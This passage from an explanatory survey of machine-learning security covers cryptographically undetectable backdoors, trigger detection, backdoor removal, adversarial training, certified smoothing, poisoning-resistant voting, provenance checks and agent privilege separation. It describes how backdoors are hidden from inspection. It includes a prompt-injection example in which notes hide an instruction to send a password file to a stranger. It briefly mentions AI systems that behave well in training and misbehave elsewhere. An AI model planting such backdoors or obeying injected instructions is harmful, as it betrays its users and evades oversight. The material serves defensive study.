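2. A second circuit activates a backdoor if part of the input is a seed that generates a stored string, but the string is truly random. Almost certainly no seed generates it, so this circuit behaves exactly like the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
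3. The attacker's circuit stores a string generated from a seed that the attacker knows. No efficient test can tell this string from a random one, so this circuit is indistinguishable from the second.

So no efficient test can tell the attacker's circuit from the honest one. Adding a signature check prevents anyone but the attacker from making new triggered inputs, even if they have seen old ones.

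For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker can hide a code in ordinary-looking text, but they don't construct a practical way to do this. Their language-model backdoor also lacks the protection against copying, and they describe all their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues call this kind of obfuscation far from practical. Developers don't normally release obfuscated models, so an obfuscated network would attract suspicion today.

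Two papers from May 2026 study backdoors in networks closer to those in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that nobody had tested the original constructions for visible weights on a real architecture. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, it extends one of these constructions to pretrained image classifiers and includes extensive experiments. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* covers convolutional and transformer image classifiers. It also describes earlier work that built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, but says this did not make the backdoor fully undetectable to someone who could inspect the weights.

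### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the clean function on at most a share ε of inputs.
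4. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions of a given type can label in every possible way. If ε is about 1/d or more, the attacker can change the answer on just one of those d inputs, and the defender cannot work out the correct answer from the others. If ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender almost always wins.

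The defender wins by relearning the function from small samples. Suppose d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender labels about 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. At least 80% of such samples contain no affected input, so the backdoor has no influence on the functions learned from them. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer. According to the proof, the chance of a mistake is about 0.15%.

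A network with billions of weights can have a VC dimension in the billions, so this guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs. The general strategy also takes exponential time, though it becomes efficient if the type of function involved can be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for logical circuits in general.

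Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series to single them out. If the inputs are random strings of bits, the defender can spot suspicious ones just by counting the questions each input leads to. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million leads to more than 30 questions, so an input that does is suspicious. Nobody has found an equally simple check for neural networks.

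These defences work because the trigger is chosen at random, but real attackers usually choose their own. Christiano and colleagues wanted to model a different danger, an AI system that learns to cooperate in training and misbehave elsewhere. They acknowledge that such a system would not be limited to a randomly chosen trigger either.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. The paper credits this comparison to Or Zamir.

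The method comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, choose a random number u and use

x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

This takes three calls to the program, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 45%. The result is therefore right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u makes errors very rare. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

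A similar method works for models when the true relationship between inputs and answers is close to linear. To get a trustworthy answer for an input x, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x, asks the model about both, and extrapolates from those answers to x. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. Each point on its own is a typical random input, so the attacker can't have corrupted the model's answers at many such points without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

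The defender needs no new training examples, while fitting a linear model with n inputs from scratch takes about n. But small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor of about n. An improved version reduces this growth if the noise in the real data is not malicious. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have other methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

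Averaging a model's answers over small random changes to x is a common defence against adversarial examples, but it does not give the same protection, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers at every point close to a chosen x without affecting overall accuracy.

These guarantees require the suspect model only to be accurate, which the defender can check on a random sample. They also require the true relationship between inputs and correct outputs to have a simple form that the defender knows in advance. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions has such a form, and the paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

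*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) draws the same distinction between detecting an attack and limiting its effect, but for adversarial inputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering a language model's prompts and outputs for harmful content also faces serious computational barriers.

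### What a buyer can conclude

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can guarantee that an arbitrary model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. A scanner that catches most backdoors with a fixed trigger and response is still useful, even if it misses others.

The constructions also require more control than many attackers have. A model's supplier can choose its random numbers or add a signature checker, but someone who slips 250 documents into a training set can't. Simpler backdoors already get past many tests, so a malicious supplier has little reason to use advanced cryptography. None of these papers reports a real attack of this kind.

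The signature backdoor would be easiest to use in a model that customers can reach only over the internet. The supplier could put the signature check in ordinary software in front of the model, without changing any weights. Customers would see only inputs and outputs, and no practical number of queries would reveal the check. Customers who had the weights could at least run the model themselves, without the supplier's software.

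A buyer who wants more assurance than testing can give has to control how the supplier makes the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach also works only if the buyer can specify the procedure, and many buyers hire a supplier because they can't specify it themselves.

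## Can a system be protected without detecting the attack?

Yes, within limits. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing make a model's answers more stable when someone alters its input. Splitting the training data among many models limits the influence of any one example, and provenance controls keep out files that someone has swapped. Developers can also restrict an AI agent so that it can do little harm even when a hidden instruction fools the model. (The mathematical methods for removing a backdoor without finding it have the same aim, but so far they cover only simple kinds of function.)

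### Training on the worst input

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on the examples it is given. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make within the perturbation budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the problem as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

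where θ stands for the weights of the model f, x is a training image, y is its label and L is the loss. The change δ can be anything within the budget, such as a shift of up to 8 out of 255 in each pixel value. The attacker's goal is the maximum inside the brackets, and the developer's goal is the minimum outside.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch, the training program alters the images to raise the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. It computes a new attack for the next batch using the updated weights. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

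This defence has held up much better than most detectors. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured their hardened CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack at 45.8%. After years of stronger attacks, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists it at 44.04%.

### The best robust accuracy so far

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, because a developer could tune a defence to AutoAttack. It ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any of these attacks has produced. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 out of 255:

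| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). MeanSparse adds an operation to that network. The change seemed to help until an adaptive attack pushed the modified network's accuracy below that of the original.

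Training the leading model took 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's training set contains, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. More computing power alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

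In a small study, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. An attack on a hardened network sometimes changes a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Such an image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and a model that labels it by its new appearance has arguably made no mistake.

The ordinary network in the table is smaller than the leading model and had no extra data, so their similar clean accuracies are not a like-for-like comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 hardened CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. The hardened models' clean accuracy averaged 12.0 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model, which scored 99.5%, and 7.6 points below that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, with half the perturbation budget, hardened models averaged 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under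 attack.

According to Redgrave and Czajka, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images because it stops a model from using the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Redgrave and Czajka recovered some of that accuracy by leaving the most important parts of each image unaltered during training.

### Outside the trained budget

Adversarial training prepares a model for the kinds of change it has practised on. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 out of 255 and then tried 12 kinds of attack on it, including these:

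| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| Shifts of up to 8 out of 255 | 51.0% |
| Changes of colour | 56.3% |
| Artificial snow | 36.8% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 6.3% |
| Whichever of the 12 works best on each image | 1.3% |

A developer can train a model on several attacks at once, but this is slow. Training against the worst of four attacks for each image took 61 hours and gave 37.4% accuracy against an attacker who could use any of the four. Dai and colleagues also trained a network on one attack and fine-tuned it as each new one appeared. This took 27 hours and gave 34.9% accuracy, but training from scratch gave better results on two other datasets.

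Training a model to resist larger changes of the same kind also reduces its accuracy. In *SORA* (2026), raising the training budget from 4 to 16 out of 255 in a fast version of adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 87.9% to 67.7% and accuracy under attack from 66.9% to 27.1%. Another fast method had 0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 16.

The leaderboard's order also depends on its budget. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues varied the l2-norm budget for 20 CIFAR-10 defences in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking. They also warn that a model that resists small changes spread over a whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels.

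Hardened models can do worse than standard ones on foggy images. In an example in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the leaderboard's documentation, a standard model correctly classified 74% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three hardened models correctly classified between 22% and 39%. But adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage.

### Averaging over random noise

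RobustBench results show only that no known attack has done better, while a certified defence guarantees that no attack within its limit can. Randomised smoothing is the certified method that scales best to large image classifiers. For an image x, the smoothed classifier gives the answer that the original model would choose most often across many copies of x, each with random noise added.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change while the l2 norm of the attacker's change is below

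R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64

The proof is based on the worst model consistent with these probabilities. With two classes, that model has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90% of the noisy copies lie on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. The attacker has to move the image that far before half the copies fall on the wrong side. The theorem holds for any model with these probabilities, even if the attacker knows every weight.

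A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to each value if the change is spread evenly over the image. In a CIFAR-10 image, each value can shift by about 3 out of 255. In a 224 × 224 colour image, each value can shift by less than half of the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record. An attacker could instead make a much larger change to a few pixels.

More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides details that the model needs. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show the conflict:

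| Noise σ | Correct with no attack | l2 radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Later methods remove much of the noise with an image generator before classifying each copy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports about 74% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev choose a noise level for each image, because no single level works well for both small and large radii. This adds about 60% to the computation needed to run the classifier.

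The exact probabilities are unknown, so the program must estimate them from samples. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the program can certify a radius of only about 1.2. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to about 1.9. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that the remaining chance of error and the thousands of model runs per image make smoothing unsuitable for critical uses, and develops networks with an exact guarantee instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with direct calculation.

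### Letting many models vote

A similar guarantee exists for poisoned training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi divide the training examples into separate groups by a fixed rule, train one model on each group, and have the models vote on every input. However an attacker designs a poisoned example, it can corrupt only the model trained on its group.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on an image, with 620 for "dog", 300 for "cat" and 80 for other answers. The attacker does the most damage by moving a vote from "dog" to "cat", which narrows the lead of 320 by two. After 159 changed examples, "dog" still wins by 461 to 459. The 160th can produce a tie at 460, so the answer survives 160 changes only if ties go to "dog". In general, the answer is safe from r changes if

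2 × r < votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up

This assumes that a changed example stays in its group. If the rule can move it to a different group, one change can corrupt two models, and the guarantee covers only 79 changes.

The guarantee holds without anyone having to find the poison, and it applies equally to clean-label poisoning and to inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger. However, each model trains on very little data. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 1,000 groups leaves 50 for each model, or about five per class. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

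Splitting the training data among many models is less practical for large language models. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Split among 1,000 models, that would be 260 million tokens each, enough at their usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to train a model with 13 million parameters, a thousandth the size of the original. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models for every answer and find a way to count votes when models express the same answer in different words.

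Even then, 250 poisoned documents could reach 250 different models, so an answer would be safe only if it led by more than 500 votes. The same rule would suppress rare knowledge. If only 250 documents described an uncommon disease, at most 250 models could learn about it from them, and the other 750 could outvote those 250.

Researchers have therefore tried related methods that need less computation. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), by Chong Xiang and colleagues, has a language model answer a question once for each passage it looks up, using only that passage. A program then combines the answers so that a few corrupted passages cannot determine the result. This requires no retraining, but it doesn't protect against poison in the model's own training data. *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model* (2024) combines the predictions of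 a large, untrusted model with those of a small one trained on trusted data. This can weaken the effect of poison, but it doesn't guarantee that a given number of poisoned documents won't change an answer.

A developer could also split only the fine-tuning data and train a small set of added weights on each group. This would take far less compute than repeating pretraining, but all the models would share any backdoor already in the original model.

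### Checking where files came from

Provenance controls record where data and models come from and whether anyone has changed them since. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct another file with the same hash. If a dataset's makers publish a hash for each image, a developer can compute the hash of each downloaded image and discard those that do not match.

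A strict check stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures, even if the new pictures look normal. But it also rejects harmless changes, such as a website saving a photograph in a smaller size. For LAION-400M, it would discard the roughly 175 million images that Carlini and colleagues found had changed, more than two-fifths of the dataset.

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash beside it. Publishers can guard against this by signing the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed a dataset or model checkpoint and that nobody has altered it since. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of a tool for signing model files.

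A valid signature does not mean that the contents are safe. If an attacker poisoned a web page before the dataset's makers computed the page's hash, the poisoned page passes every later hash check. The same is true of a vandalised Wikipedia article saved in a snapshot, a backdoor planted by the supplier who signed the model, and number lists from a reputable teacher model with an unknown bias. An attacker who steals a publisher's key can also sign malicious files as the publisher.

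Buying or collecting data only from trusted sources closes some of these gaps, but developers who want hundreds of billions of tokens can't vet every author. They can set different rules for different sources, such as accepting a web page only after it has stayed unchanged for some weeks, which gives others time to notice vandalism. If developers also record which sources each model trained on, then when they learn that a source was poisoned, they can identify the affected models and retrain them without it.

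### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent that reads email or web pages may follow an indirect prompt injection, however well its developer has trained it. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), assumes that this will happen and limits the consequences:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
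2. A second model reads the outside text and extracts the values that the program needs, such as a date or an address. It has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who is allowed to see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks these records against fixed rules. If an action breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the user.

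Suppose a user asks the agent to send Tuesday's meeting notes to a colleague named Priya, and the notes contain a hidden instruction to send a password file to a stranger. The program contains no step that opens the password file, and nothing in the notes can add one. An attacker could still put a false address for Priya in the notes. If the program uses that address, the software can stop the email because it tracks which data came from an untrusted document. This separation of privileges doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

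On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

CaMeL has difficulty with tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. If a user writes "do whatever the email from my landlord asks", the planning model cannot write the program in advance, and following the email's instructions would give control to anyone who can forge one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a more flexible planner called FIDES. It labels information by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and hides untrusted text from the planning model unless a task requires it. Once the model has seen such text, FIDES restricts what it may do next.

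Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen lose more performance, since they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a design in which a trusted planner writes out all the possible branches before the agent sees anything. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker who controls what appears on the screen can also steer the agent into a branch that the planner allowed but the user did not want.

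None of these designs ensures that the text is true. A hidden instruction can still make the second model write a false summary, and the user may act on it. The rules can also fail if they require confirmation so often that users approve everything.

### Assumptions and costs

| Defence | What it assumes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The attacker uses changes like those in training | About nine times the computing per training step, and lower clean accuracy |
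| Randomised smoothing | The change is small in the l2 norm | Thousands of model runs per certificate, and lower clean accuracy |
| Partition and vote | Few poisoned examples, each reaching one or two models | Many models to train and run, each with little data |
| Provenance controls | The source was honest and the recorded version was clean | Record-keeping, and the loss of files that changed harmlessly |
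| Privilege separation | The planner can choose the steps without reading untrusted text, and the rules are right | Unfinished tasks, more tokens and requests for confirmation |

These defences cannot replace one another. Smoothing a backdoored classifier can produce a valid certificate for a wrong answer, because the theorem guarantees only that the answer is stable. An agent built on a poisoned model may follow its program exactly and still give biased advice, even if every file has a valid signature.

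For developers of language-model systems, provenance controls and privilege separation are the most practical of the five defences today, because neither requires training a new model. Adversarial training makes sense for an image classifier whose likely attackers can make only small changes to images, if its owner can accept more mistakes on ordinary images. Partition-and-vote suits small models with plenty of data for each group, where a wrong answer would be harmful enough to justify running hundreds of models.
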